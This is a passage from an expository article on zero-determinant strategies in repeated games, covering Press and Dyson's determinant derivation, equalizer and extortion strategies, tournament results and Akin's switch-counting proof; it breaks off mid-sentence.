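# Zero-determinant strategies in repeated games with many players and finite action sets

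## Repeated games as random processes

A zero-determinant strategy is a rule for playing a repeated game that forces a linear equation to hold between the players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other players do. For instance, a player can use such a rule to hold an opponent's average at exactly 2 points a round. William Press and Freeman Dyson introduced these strategies in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012) for two players with two actions each, and later work extended them to any finite number of players and actions. The strategies build on an older observation that when every player reacts only to the last round, a repeated game is a simple random process whose average payoffs can be found by linear algebra.

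### Games, profiles and payoffs

In each round of a game, every player picks one action from their own list of actions without knowing the others' picks. The list of everyone's picks is the round's profile. The profile determines each player's payoff, a number that measures how much that player wants the outcome.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher designed at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). With the usual payoffs, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gets more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but if both reason this way, each gets 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists label these payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and require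 T > R > P > S. They usually also require 2R > T + S, here 6 > 5, so that two players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than two who always cooperate.

In a repeated game the same players play the same game round after round with no last round, and everyone sees the profile once a round is over. A player can then make the next action depend on what has happened so far. A strategy is a complete rule for doing this: it assigns to every possible history a probability for each of the player's actions. (Some papers also use "strategy" for a single action, which invites confusion.)

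Larger games need some bookkeeping, and Cheng and Li (2023), in *Design of zero-determinant strategies and its application to networked repeated games*, have a convenient system. There are $n$ players, and player $i$ has $k_i$ actions, numbered from 1 to $k_i$. A round can end in $\kappa = k_1 \times k_2 \times \dots \times k_n$ different profiles. Cheng and Li list them in alphabetical order as $s^1, \dots, s^\kappa$, with the last player's action changing fastest. Three players with two, three and two actions have 12 profiles, and the list begins (1,1,1), (1,1,2), (1,2,1). In the prisoner's dilemma, with C as action 1 and D as action 2, there are four: CC, CD, DC, DD, player 1's action always first. Player $i$'s payoffs in this order form the payoff vector $V_i$, so that

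$$V_1 = (3, 0, 5, 1), \qquad V_2 = (3, 5, 0, 1).$$

### Memory-one strategies

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a tournament in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, which won that tournament and a second one. A player who uses tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move (Akin 2012, *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*).

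Tit-for-tat is a memory-one strategy, meaning that the probability of each next action depends only on the last profile. For any such strategy, let $p_{i,j}^r$ be the probability that player $i$ takes action $j$ next when the last profile was $s^r$, and let $p_{i,j} = (p_{i,j}^1, \dots, p_{i,j}^\kappa)$. Player $i$ must take some action, so the vectors $p_{i,1}, \dots, p_{i,k_i}$ add up to a vector of ones and only $k_i - 1$ of them are free. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player therefore needs only one vector of four cooperation probabilities. If player 1 uses tit-for-tat, then $p_{1,1} = (1, 0, 1, 0)$, because player 1 cooperates after CC and DC, where player 2 cooperated, and defects after CD and DD. If player 2 uses it, then $p_{2,1} = (1, 1, 0, 0)$, because player 2 copies player 1, whose action comes first in the profile. Press and Dyson, and also Akin, write each player's probabilities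 with that player's own action first, which makes tit-for-tat $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ for both players. Swapping the two middle entries of player 2's vector converts between the two conventions.

Press and Dyson proved that restricting attention to such short memories loses less generality than one would think. Suppose player 1 reacts only to the last round while player 2 reacts to the last thousand. The payoffs depend only on how often each profile comes up. Averaging player 2's behaviour after each profile over the older histories that preceded it gives a memory-one strategy that produces the same payoffs against player 1 as the original. The averaging uses the histories that this particular pair generates, so player 2 may need a different memory-one substitute for each opponent.

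### From two strategies to a Markov chain

Let both players of the prisoner's dilemma use memory-one strategies, and shorten $p_{1,1}^r$ to $p^r$ and $p_{2,1}^r$ to $q^r$. If the last profile was $s^r$, player 1 cooperates with probability $p^r$ and player 2 with probability $q^r$. They choose independently, so the probabilities multiply. The next profile is CC with probability $p^r q^r$, CD with probability $p^r(1-q^r)$, DC with probability $(1-p^r)q^r$, and DD with probability $(1-p^r)(1-q^r)$. These four numbers are column $r$ of the transition matrix

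$$L = \begin{pmatrix} p^1q^1 & p^2q^2 & p^3q^3 & p^4q^4 \\ p^1(1-q^1) & p^2(1-q^2) & p^3(1-q^3) & p^4(1-q^4) \\ (1-p^1)q^1 & (1-p^2)q^2 & (1-p^3)q^3 & (1-p^4)q^4 \\ (1-p^1)(1-q^1) & (1-p^2)(1-q^2) & (1-p^3)(1-q^3) & (1-p^4)(1-q^4) \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the vector $x(t)$ holds the probabilities of the four profiles in round $t$, then $x(t+1) = L\,x(t)$. This process is a Markov chain, because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (2026) uses the same chain for two players with any finite action sets, and the multiplication extends to any number of players. Many papers print the transpose of $L$, whose rows are the columns of $L$.

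A stationary distribution is a set of probabilities $u$ for the profiles that the chain leaves unchanged: $L u = u$, with the entries of $u$ adding up to 1. If every $p^r$ and $q^r$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, every entry of $L$ is positive. There is then exactly one stationary distribution, and the chain settles into it from any first round. Player $i$'s long-run average payoff per round, the expected payoff $Ec_i$, is the payoff vector weighted by these probabilities:

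$$Ec_i = V_i \cdot u.$$

Take a pair of strategies as an example. Player 1 plays a slightly unreliable tit-for-tat, cooperating with probability 0.9 after player 2 cooperated and 0.1 after player 2 defected. Player 2 is more forgiving and cooperates with probability 0.9 after player 1 cooperated and 0.4 after player 1 defected. In the common order of profiles, $p_{1,1} = (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1)$ and $p_{2,1} = (0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4)$, which gives

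$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.81 & 0.09 & 0.36 & 0.04 \\ 0.09 & 0.01 & 0.54 & 0.06 \\ 0.09 & 0.81 & 0.04 & 0.36 \\ 0.01 & 0.09 & 0.06 & 0.54 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In general one finds $u$ by solving four linear equations. This pair allows a shortcut, because each player reacts only to the other's last action. Let $x$ and $y$ be the long-run frequencies with which player 1 and player 2 cooperate. Then $x = 0.1 + 0.8y$ and $y = 0.4 + 0.5x$, so $x = 0.7$ and $y = 0.75$. The two players' actions within a round are also independent in the long run: player 1's next action depends only on player 2's last one and vice versa, so independence in one round carries over to the next. Multiplying the frequencies gives

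$$u = (0.525,\ 0.175,\ 0.225,\ 0.075),$$

and multiplying $L$ by this vector does return it. Player 1 averages $3(0.525) + 0(0.175) + 5(0.225) + 1(0.075) = 2.775$ points a round, and player 2 averages 2.525. Player 2's forgiveness costs a quarter of a point relative to player 1. The first round hardly matters, since whatever gap there is between the current cooperation frequencies and 0.7 and 0.75 shrinks by 60% every two rounds.

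When some of a strategy's probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, the long-run payoffs can depend on the first profile. If both players use strict tit-for-tat and start at CD, play alternates between CD and DC for ever. Akin points out that the probabilities of the profiles never settle in such a case, but that their averages over time always do when both players use memory-one strategies. Here the average is $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, worth 2.5 to each player. The same two players would average 3 if they started at CC and only 1 if they started at DD. A small chance of error removes this dependence. If each player takes the wrong action with probability 1/1000 in each round, the stationary distribution gives every profile probability 1/4, and both players average 2.25 wherever they start.

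With longer memories, even the long-run average payoff may not exist. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, imagine two players who cooperate for 10 rounds, defect for the next 100, cooperate for the following 1,000, and so on. Their running average payoff keeps swinging between roughly 2.8 and 1.2, so it never converges.

### Two meanings of "evolutionary game"

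The literature on these strategies comes partly from control theory and partly from biology, and the two fields use the term "evolutionary game" to mean different things.

In *A Formula for Designing Zero-Determinant Strategies*, Cheng (2021) uses "evolutionary game" to mean an infinitely repeated game in which each player chooses the next action based on the last profile. The profile evolves according to $x(t+1) = L\,x(t)$, while the players and their strategies stay the same. The control-theory paper *Game Theoretic Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) has a networked version, in which players sit on the nodes of a graph, each linked pair plays a basic game, and everyone updates by a rule that uses local information. Cheng and Li (2023) switched to the plainer term "repeated game" for the same object.

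Biologists use evolutionary game theory to study populations in which strategies become more or less common according to the payoffs they earn. John Maynard Smith and George Price popularized this approach with a 1973 study of animal conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), the evolution can also be cultural, meaning a change in beliefs and norms over time. In the simplest model, a strategy's share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. Suppose half of a large population always cooperates in a one-round prisoner's dilemma and half always defects, with partners meeting at random. If cooperators earn 1.5 on average and defectors earn 3, the population average is 2.25, so the cooperators' share drops from one half to one third in a single generation and keeps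 falling.

A model can contain both processes. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026), pairs of individuals play an infinitely repeated game, and the stationary distribution of their Markov chain gives their payoffs. On a slower timescale, each individual either tries a random new strategy or compares payoffs with a randomly chosen role model. The better the role model has done, the more likely the individual is to copy its strategy. The term "evolutionary opponent" in Press and Dyson's title is looser than either usage and means a single player who keeps adjusting a strategy to raise their own score, without ever considering what the other player is trying to do.

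### What one player seemed able to control

The stationary distribution depends on the strategies of both players. In the prisoner's dilemma that makes eight probabilities, of which player 1 sets four, and it is natural to expect that player 2 can push the pair of average payoffs around a good deal by varying the other four. With the unreliable tit-for-tat from the example above, that is what happens:

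| Player 2's probability of cooperating | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in every round | 1.202 | 1.602 |
| 0.5 in every round | 2.250 | 2.250 |
| 0.9 in every round | 3.042 | 2.642 |
| 0.9 after C, 0.4 after D | 2.775 | 2.525 |

No straight line runs through these four pairs of payoffs, so player 1's strategy imposes no linear equation on them.

The folk theorem, the best-known general result about repeated games, encouraged the same view. It applies to every pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than the other could hold them down to (here 1 point). Each such pair arises from some pair of strategies that neither player would gain by abandoning alone. Many divisions are therefore possible, but sustaining any one of them depends on both players' strategies.

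Strict tit-for-tat was a familiar exception, but it only makes the two average payoffs equal, because a player who copies the opponent's previous move defects as often as the opponent, give or take one round. Press and Dyson remark that someone who knew only this case might have concluded that a player who ties the two scores together must tie them fairly. They report that people generally assumed at the time that no simple strategy lets one player enforce a claim to an unfair share.

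Part of that assumption was already out of date, because Boerlijst and colleagues had proved in 1997 that one player can fix the other's payoff. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, for every value between 1 and 3 there is a memory-one strategy against which all opponents average exactly that value, however elaborate their play. They called such strategies equalizers and remarked on how they relate to the folk theorem. An equalizer does not fix its user's own payoff. Press and Dyson, who knew of no earlier recognition of zero-determinant strategies, found the whole family to which equalizers and tit-for-tat belong, including strategies that hold the two players' payoffs in an unequal proportion. According to Akin, the discovery came as a surprise because so many people had already worked on exactly this Markov chain.

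## 2012: a determinant that fixes a payoff relation

*On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), a discussion on the website Edge, recounts how the result was found. Press was searching by computer for pairs of memory-one strategies in which each player would lose by switching to another strategy. His program kept crashing, at a different point each time, and he eventually saw that all these points lay on a single plane. He had written the program assuming that a player's strategy always affects that player's own payoff, but at these points it did not. He took the puzzle to Dyson, who e-mailed back the general result a day later.

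### One column for each player

The derivation uses only the Markov chain and undergraduate linear algebra. Press and Dyson call player 1 X ("she") and player 2 Y ("he"), and write $s_X$ and $s_Y$ for the expected payoffs $Ec_1$ and $Ec_2$. They work with $M$, the transpose of $L$.

Each row of $M$ adds up to 1, so each row of $M' = M - I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, adds up to 0. The four columns of $M'$ therefore sum to the zero vector, so the determinant of $M'$ is 0. The stationary distribution $u$ satisfies $u^T M = u^T$, or equivalently $u^T M' = 0$.

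The adjugate of $M'$ is the transposed matrix of its signed 3 × 3 subdeterminants. Every square matrix satisfies $\mathrm{Adj}(M')\,M' = \det(M')\,I$, which is 0 here, so each row $r$ of the adjugate satisfies $rM' = 0$, as $u^T$ does. If the chain has only one stationary distribution, each row is a multiple of it.

The $r$-th entry in the fourth row of the adjugate of $M'$ is the signed determinant of the matrix left after deleting row $r$ and the last column of $M'$. Multiplying the four entries by any four numbers $f_1, \dots, f_4$ and adding the products therefore gives the expansion, along the last column, of the 4 × 4 determinant whose first three columns are those of $M'$ and whose last column is $f$.

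One more manipulation separates the players. Adding one column to another leaves a determinant unchanged, so Press and Dyson add the first column to the second and to the third. The first two columns of $M$ hold the probabilities of CC and CD, which together make up the probability that X cooperates. The first and third hold CC and DC, which together make up the probability that Y cooperates. With both players' probabilities in the common order CC, CD, DC, DD, the result is

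$$D(p,q,f) = \det\begin{pmatrix} p^1q^1-1 & p^1-1 & q^1-1 & f_1 \\ p^2q^2 & p^2-1 & q^2 & f_2 \\ p^3q^3 & p^3 & q^3-1 & f_3 \\ p^4q^4 & p^4 & q^4 & f_4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second column contains only X's probabilities. Each entry is her probability of cooperating next, minus 1 in the two rows where she has just cooperated. Later authors named this column the Press-Dyson vector. The third column has the same form, with Y's probabilities.

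As a check, the four signed subdeterminants for the unreliable tit-for-tat and its forgiving opponent are −0.189, −0.063, −0.081 and −0.027. Dividing them by their sum, −0.36, gives the stationary distribution (0.525, 0.175, 0.225, 0.075).

The same division by the sum turns $D$ into payoffs. Since $D$ is linear in $f$, any linear combination of the two payoffs is a single fraction:

$$\alpha s_X + \beta s_Y + \gamma = \frac{D(p,q,\ \alpha V_1 + \beta V_2 + \gamma \mathbf{1})}{D(p,q,\mathbf{1})},$$

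where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. Suppose X chooses her four probabilities so that

$$(p^1-1,\ p^2-1,\ p^3,\ p^4) = \alpha V_1 + \beta V_2 + \gamma \mathbf{1}.$$

The second and fourth columns of the numerator are then identical, so the determinant is 0 whatever the other columns contain. Y's probabilities appear only in the first and third columns, so he cannot change this. X has therefore forced $\alpha s_X + \beta s_Y + \gamma = 0$ on her own. These strategies are called zero-determinant strategies because they make this determinant 0.

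The fraction is defined only when its denominator is not 0. Kevin O'Bryant raised this problem in the comments on a blog post by the mathematician Mike Shulman, *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), and Shulman worked through some cases. For example, if both players use strict tit-for-tat, the first column consists of zeros and the formula gives 0/0. The two players' average payoffs depend on the first round but are always equal, so the relation still holds, although this proof does not cover the case. A later proof without determinants does not have this gap.

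### What X can and cannot fix

X can enforce a given payoff relation if and only if the four cooperation probabilities it requires all lie between 0 and 1. Press and Dyson work through three cases.

In the first, X sets $\alpha = 0$, which removes her own payoff from the equation and leaves $s_Y = -\gamma/\beta$. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the four conditions are $p^1 - 1 = 3\beta + \gamma$, $p^2 - 1 = 5\beta + \gamma$, $p^3 = \gamma$ and $p^4 = \beta + \gamma$. Eliminating $\beta$ and $\gamma$ leaves $p^1$ and $p^4$ free and determines the rest:

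$$p^2 = 2p^1 - 1 - p^4, \qquad p^3 = \tfrac12(1 - p^1 + 3p^4), \qquad s_Y = \frac{(1-p^1)\cdot 1 + p^4 \cdot 3}{(1-p^1) + p^4}.$$

Y's payoff is a weighted average of $P = 1$, the payoff for mutual defection, and $R = 3$, the payoff for mutual cooperation, with weights $1-p^1$ and $p^4$. X can therefore fix Y's payoff at any value from $P$ to $R$, but at no other. Valid probabilities exist for every value in this range because small weights put $p^2$ slightly below 1 and $p^3$ slightly above 0. X needs equal weights to hold Y's payoff at 2. Setting both to 0.2, for example, gives the strategy (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

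Press and Dyson describe a new use for such equalizers. X can change the payoff she sets for Y, so she can make it depend on anything she likes, such as some arbitrary feature of his last 1,000 moves. If Y keeps adjusting his play to raise his payoff, he will learn to produce that feature. X has to change the payoff slowly, because she can learn how Y is behaving only by averaging over many rounds.

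In the second case X tries to fix her own payoff by setting $\beta = 0$. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so $p^1 - 1 \le 0 \le p^4$, which gives $\alpha R + \gamma \le \alpha P + \gamma$ and hence $\alpha \le 0$. Similarly, $p^2 - 1 \le 0 \le p^3$ gives $\alpha S + \gamma \le \alpha T + \gamma$ and hence $\alpha \ge 0$. This leaves only $\alpha = \gamma = 0$, which gives the strategy (1, 1, 0, 0). X then repeats her first action forever, and the enforced relation is 0 = 0. We can also see without algebra that X cannot fix her own payoff, because she gets at most 1 in any round against a player who always defects and at least 3 against one who always cooperates, so no strategy can give her the same average against both.

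The third case is extortion. X demands that her surplus over the mutual-defection payoff be $\chi$ times Y's surplus, with $\chi > 1$:

$$s_X - P = \chi\,(s_Y - P).$$

With the usual payoffs, the strategies that enforce this are

$$p = \bigl(1 - 2\phi(\chi-1),\ \ 1 - \phi(4\chi+1),\ \ \phi(\chi+4),\ \ 0\bigr), \qquad 0 < \phi \le \frac{1}{4\chi+1}.$$

The number $\phi$ scales the whole Press-Dyson vector without changing the payoff relation. X never cooperates after mutual defection, and for every $\chi$, a small enough $\phi$ gives valid probabilities. For $\chi = 3$, the largest possible $\phi$ is 1/13, and half that value, 1/26, gives the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0).

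Suppose Y always cooperates against this strategy. Then only CC and DC occur. If $x$ is the frequency with which X cooperates, $x = \tfrac{11}{13}x + \tfrac{7}{26}(1-x)$, so $x = 7/11$. X averages $3 \cdot \tfrac{7}{11} + 5 \cdot \tfrac{4}{11} = \tfrac{41}{11}$, about 3.73, and Y averages $3 \cdot \tfrac{7}{11} = \tfrac{21}{11}$, about 1.91. The surpluses over 1 are 30/11 and 10/11, and the first is three times the second. The same calculation for opponents who ignore the history gives these averages:

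| How often Y cooperates | X pins Y at 2: X's average | X pins Y at 2: Y's average | X extorts with factor 3: X's average | X extorts with factor 3: Y's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 3.667 | 2 | 3.727 | 1.909 |
| Half the time | 2.357 | 2 | 2.563 | 1.521 |
| Never | 0.750 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Pinning Y's payoff can hurt X, who gets only 0.75 against a constant defector, less than if she defected too. Extortion never leaves her below 1, but her gain depends on Y because the relation fixes only the ratio of the two surpluses. Y does best by cooperating in every round, which brings X $(2+13\chi)/(2+3\chi)$ and Y $(12+3\chi)/(2+3\chi)$. As $\chi$ grows, X's best payoff approaches 13/3 while Y's falls towards 1, where he would have no reason to cooperate, so X has to leave him some surplus.

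Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, since setting $\chi = 1$ and $\phi = 1/5$ in the formula gives (1, 0, 1, 0). The demanded ratio is then 1, so both players get the same payoff. With $\chi = 1$, smaller positive values of $\phi$ give other strategies that equalize the payoffs, such as (1, 1/2, 1/2, 0), which cooperates again half the time after the opponent defects against its cooperation.

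### Longer memories

The determinant has room for only four of Y's probabilities, so by itself it covers only opponents who react to the last round. The averaging theorem of Press and Dyson extends it to everyone else, and its proof is short. Let $H_0$ be the part of the history that X reacts to, here the last profile, and $H_1$ the older history that only Y uses. Given the history, the players choose independently. The long-run frequency of X doing $x$ while Y does $y$ is therefore

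$$\sum_{H_0,H_1} P(x \mid H_0)\,P(y \mid H_0,H_1)\,P(H_0,H_1) = \sum_{H_0} P(x \mid H_0)\,P(y \mid H_0)\,P(H_0).$$

X's factor does not contain $H_1$, so one can first average Y's factor over the older histories. This reduces Y's rule to $P(y \mid H_0)$, a memory-one strategy. To X, Y's use of old history looks like randomness in Y's moves.

Against a fixed memory-one player, then, Y can do as well with some memory-one strategy as with any longer-memory strategy. Changing his strategy quickly does not help him either, because each row of $M$ depends on only one of Y's four probabilities, and linearly, so a sequence of changing probabilities has the same effect as their average.

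The theorem is weaker than the claim that long memories are useless, though later work sometimes quotes it that way. Glynatsi and Knight (2019), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, report as one of the main findings of 2012 that short memory "was all that was needed", and then show where that fails. They drew pairs of random memory-one opponents and searched for the single strategy that did best against both, once among memory-one strategies and once among strategies that also take account of the opponent's first two moves. In 152 trials the longer memory never did worse and often did better. This is consistent with the theorem because a player may need a different memory-one substitute against each opponent, and remembering a few moves helps to tell the opponents apart.

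The theorem also assumes that Y knows which histories will occur. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) points out that a player with a long memory cannot know before the game which outcomes to average over, so the equivalent strategy can be determined only afterward.

The substitution also does not preserve what would happen if X changed her play. If X always cooperates, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation produce identical payoffs, but only tit-for-tat punishes her if she starts to defect. Replacing a strategy with its equivalent can therefore remove a threat. The economist Drew Fudenberg gave Press the intuition that rounds have no physical link, so a player's only reason to react to the past is that the opponent does. If X reacts only to the previous round, Y needs to remember only that round, but if X watches how Y behaves over thousands of rounds, he has reason to remember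 them too.

### An opponent who climbs

X benefits from extortion only if Y ends up cooperating. Press and Dyson simulated this with X using a fixed strategy with extortion factor 5, while Y repeatedly changed his four probabilities in small steps that raised his own payoff. The direction of these steps depends on how easily Y can change each probability, so they plotted ten runs with different weightings. In all ten, Y reached his maximum payoff of 1.59 while X reached 3.94, and a much larger number of further runs ended the same way.

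Y gains by leaving full defection. Each time he cooperates after mutual defection, he loses 1 point in that round, but X then cooperates for an average of $(\chi+4)/(4\chi+1)$ extra rounds, in each of which Y gets 5 instead of 1. With factor $\chi = 5$, that is 3/7 of a round, worth 12/7 of a point, so Y's net gain is 5/7 of a point. The net gain is positive for any factor as long as $S + T > 2P$.

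Press and Dyson had no proof that Y always reaches his maximum payoff. According to Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, Chen and Zinger proved that in games with $2P < S+T < 2R$, which include those with the usual payoffs, every path along which Y keeps improving ends at this maximum, whatever the extortion factor. Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2021), in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, extended the proof to players who value future payoffs less than present ones.

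Outside that range the conclusion fails. Mirani and McAvoy took a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, where $S+T$ is less than $2P$, and let Y climb from 100 random starting points against each of 100 strategies that make the two players' payoffs rise and fall together. Against every strategy, some climbs ended in mutual defection, and the average share was about 15%. Even with the usual payoffs, climbs can fail if X's strategy is not zero-determinant. Against one such strategy, about 61% of 100,000 climbs ended with Y defecting and earning 1.06 points a round, although repeated cooperation would have earned it 2.57.

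### Extortion as an ultimatum

A player who understands what X is doing can also refuse her terms. Press and Dyson say that such a player has a theory of mind, meaning that he sees X as someone who can change her strategy in response to his. They compare his situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. With a factor of 3, Y can accept and collect a surplus of 10/11 a round. If he refuses by defecting, he loses that surplus and X loses hers of 30/11.

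Refusing extortion makes sense for Y only if X is paying attention. If she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, Y merely hurts himself by refusing. If she is watching, she may lower the extortion factor, perhaps to 1, where full cooperation gives both players 3. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which people facing computerized extortioners did hold back cooperation.

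The comparison is less exact about who makes the offer. An ultimatum game has a proposer and a responder, but both players have the same role in the prisoner's dilemma, so Y can issue an ultimatum too. If X demands three times Y's surplus and Y demands three times X's, both surpluses must be 0, and each player averages 1. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak raised this problem in the discussion with Press and Dyson on Edge, noting that a successful extortioner in a population will meet more and more of its own kind.

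Press suggested a better arrangement for two players who both know the theory. Each sets the other's payoff to 3. Neither can gain by defecting, because neither controls their own payoff. If one breaks the agreement and the other's payoff drops, the injured player lowers the offender's payoff by the same amount for the same length of time, then restores it. Two tit-for-tat players have no guarantee of 3 each, as they can get stuck at any of several equal payoffs. The weakness of Press's treaty is that a player who harms the other does not lower their own payoff until the punishment arrives.

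### Did unfairness triumph?

The writer William Poundstone introduced the result on Edge with the claim that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all". Quanta Magazine likewise wrote that it suggested the best strategies were selfish ones. Shulman called it a discovery of the first order but objected to this reading. Tit-for-tat became famous in tournaments, where each program plays many others and the highest total wins. It can never finish a match ahead, because it copies its opponent's last move, but it succeeds by taking part in many high-scoring matches. An extortioner, by contrast, tends to come out ahead in matches where both players score little. Against tit-for-tat it only ties, because tit-for-tat enforces equal payoffs and the extortioner enforces a threefold surplus, and both relations can hold only when both players average 1.

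His argument implies that extortioners should win many tournament matches but collect few points. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin had already run a tournament of 19 strategies, and Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* lists the placings. An extortioner with factor 2 came second by matches won and 18th by average score. A generous zero-determinant strategy, whose user falls short of 3 by twice as much as the opponent does, came first by average score and 16th by matches won.

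A much larger field of 204 strategies, which Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, played against one another, produced the same pattern:

| Strategy | Rank by score | Points per round | Share of matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained strategy | 1 | 2.944 | 23% |
| Generous zero-determinant, as above | 31 | 2.721 | 0% |
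| Tit-for-tat | 69 | 2.638 | 0% |
| Extortion, factor 2 | 200 | 1.821 | 85% |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.808 | 93% |

Shulman was right about extortion. The word "dominate" in Press and Dyson's title can mislead, because in game theory a dominant strategy does at least as well as every alternative against every opponent. Extortion with factor 3 fails this test, since it earns 3.73 against an unconditional cooperator, from whom a constant defector would get 5, and 1 against tit-for-tat, with whom a cooperator would get 3. Its narrower advantage is that a single opponent who keeps improving his own score ends up giving X more than he gets himself.

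Shulman's other premise, that tit-for-tat or a close variant almost always collects the most points, has held up less well. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving code of the 63 original entries and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and they concluded that the original field was especially favourable to it. When they entered every strategy they had, the best of Axelrod's old entries came 16th, according to the summary of the paper on Vincent Knight's website. Almost all of the 15 strategies above it were complex and had been trained by reinforcement learning.

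## 2012 to 2015: a proof that needs no determinant

The determinant proof needs a separate averaging theorem to cover opponents with long memories, and its formula fails when the Markov chain has more than one stationary distribution. Akin's 2012 paper contains a proof that avoids both problems. It uses no matrices and relies only on the fact that a player must take up an action about as often as they drop it.

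Later authors call the result Akin's lemma or Akin's identity, but Akin credits the proof to Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. In their 2013 paper, *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, they write that they follow the method Boerlijst and colleagues used for equalizers in 1997.

### Counting switches

Take any finite game with any number of players. Player $i$ uses a memory-one strategy, and the others do whatever they like. Let $x(t)$ list the probabilities of the profiles in round $t$, and let $w_t$ be the probability that player $i$ plays action $j$ in that round. Adding up the probabilities of the profiles that contain this action gives

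$$\xi_{i,j} \cdot x(t) = w_t.$$

Whatever the earlier history, player $i$ plays $j$ in the next round with probability $p_{i,j}^r$ if the last profile was $s^r$. Averaging over the last profile gives

$$p_{i,j} \cdot x(t) = w_{t+1}.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $(p_{i,j} - \xi_{i,j}) \cdot x(t) = w_{t+1} - w_t$. When we add this up over rounds 1 to $T$, all the terms in the middle cancel:

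$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_{i,j} - \xi_{i,j}) \cdot x(t) = w_{T+1} - w_1.$$

Both probabilities on the right lie between 0 and 1, so their difference is at most 1 in absolute value. The average of the left side over $T$ rounds is therefore at most $1/T$ in absolute value, and it tends to 0 as $T$ grows.

The other players appear in this proof only through $x(t)$, so the equation holds even if they remember every round, change strategies, coordinate their moves or see player $i$'s move before choosing their own.

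Often the average of $x(1), \dots, x(T)$ approaches a fixed distribution $v$ as $T$ grows. This is the limit-of-means distribution, and the players' expected payoffs are their payoff vectors weighted by $v$. The identity then becomes

$$(p_{i,j} - \xi_{i,j}) \cdot v = 0.$$

We can check it on the unreliable tit-for-tat (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and its forgiving opponent, where the long-run frequencies of CC, CD, DC and DD were 0.525, 0.175, 0.225 and 0.075. Player 1 switches from C to D in $0.1(0.525) + 0.9(0.175) = 0.21$ of all rounds, and from D to C in $0.9(0.225) + 0.1(0.075) = 0.21$.

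### The difference from always repeating

The vector $\xi_{i,j}$ lists the probabilities with which a player who always repeats their own last action plays $j$, which are 1 if they have just played $j$ and 0 otherwise. Akin calls this strategy Repeat. The Press-Dyson vector $p_{i,j} - \xi_{i,j}$ is therefore the difference between a player's strategy and Repeat.

After a profile in which the player chose $j$, its entry is minus the probability of switching away from $j$, so it lies between −1 and 0. After any other profile, the entry is the probability of switching to $j$, which lies between 0 and 1. As Ueda (2022) also notes in *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, a player's Press-Dyson vectors for all their actions add up to zero, because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1.

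Every memory-one strategy except Repeat puts a constraint on how often the profiles occur. *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* (2020) lists these constraints for strategies in the prisoner's dilemma that leave nothing to chance, including the following five:

| Player 1's strategy | Cooperation after CC, CD, DC, DD | Press-Dyson vector | Constraint on long-run frequencies |
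|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | DC and DD have frequency 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 1, 0) | CD is as frequent as DC |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, −1, 0, 1) | CD is as frequent as DD |
| Grim | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0, 0) | CD has frequency 0 |
| Repeat | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | None |

A strategy is zero-determinant when its constraint on frequencies is also a constraint on payoffs. Tit-for-tat qualifies because its vector is $(0, -1, 1, 0) = \tfrac15(V_1 - V_2)$. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. Its vector is not a linear combination of $V_1$, $V_2$ and a constant, so it does not force the payoffs onto a line.

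Akin shows how close such a strategy comes. In the prisoner's dilemma, one extra vector, $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, is enough to write any Press-Dyson vector as a combination. Every memory-one strategy except Repeat therefore enforces an equation in the two payoffs and the frequency $m$ of rounds in which the players' actions differ. For win-stay, lose-shift it is

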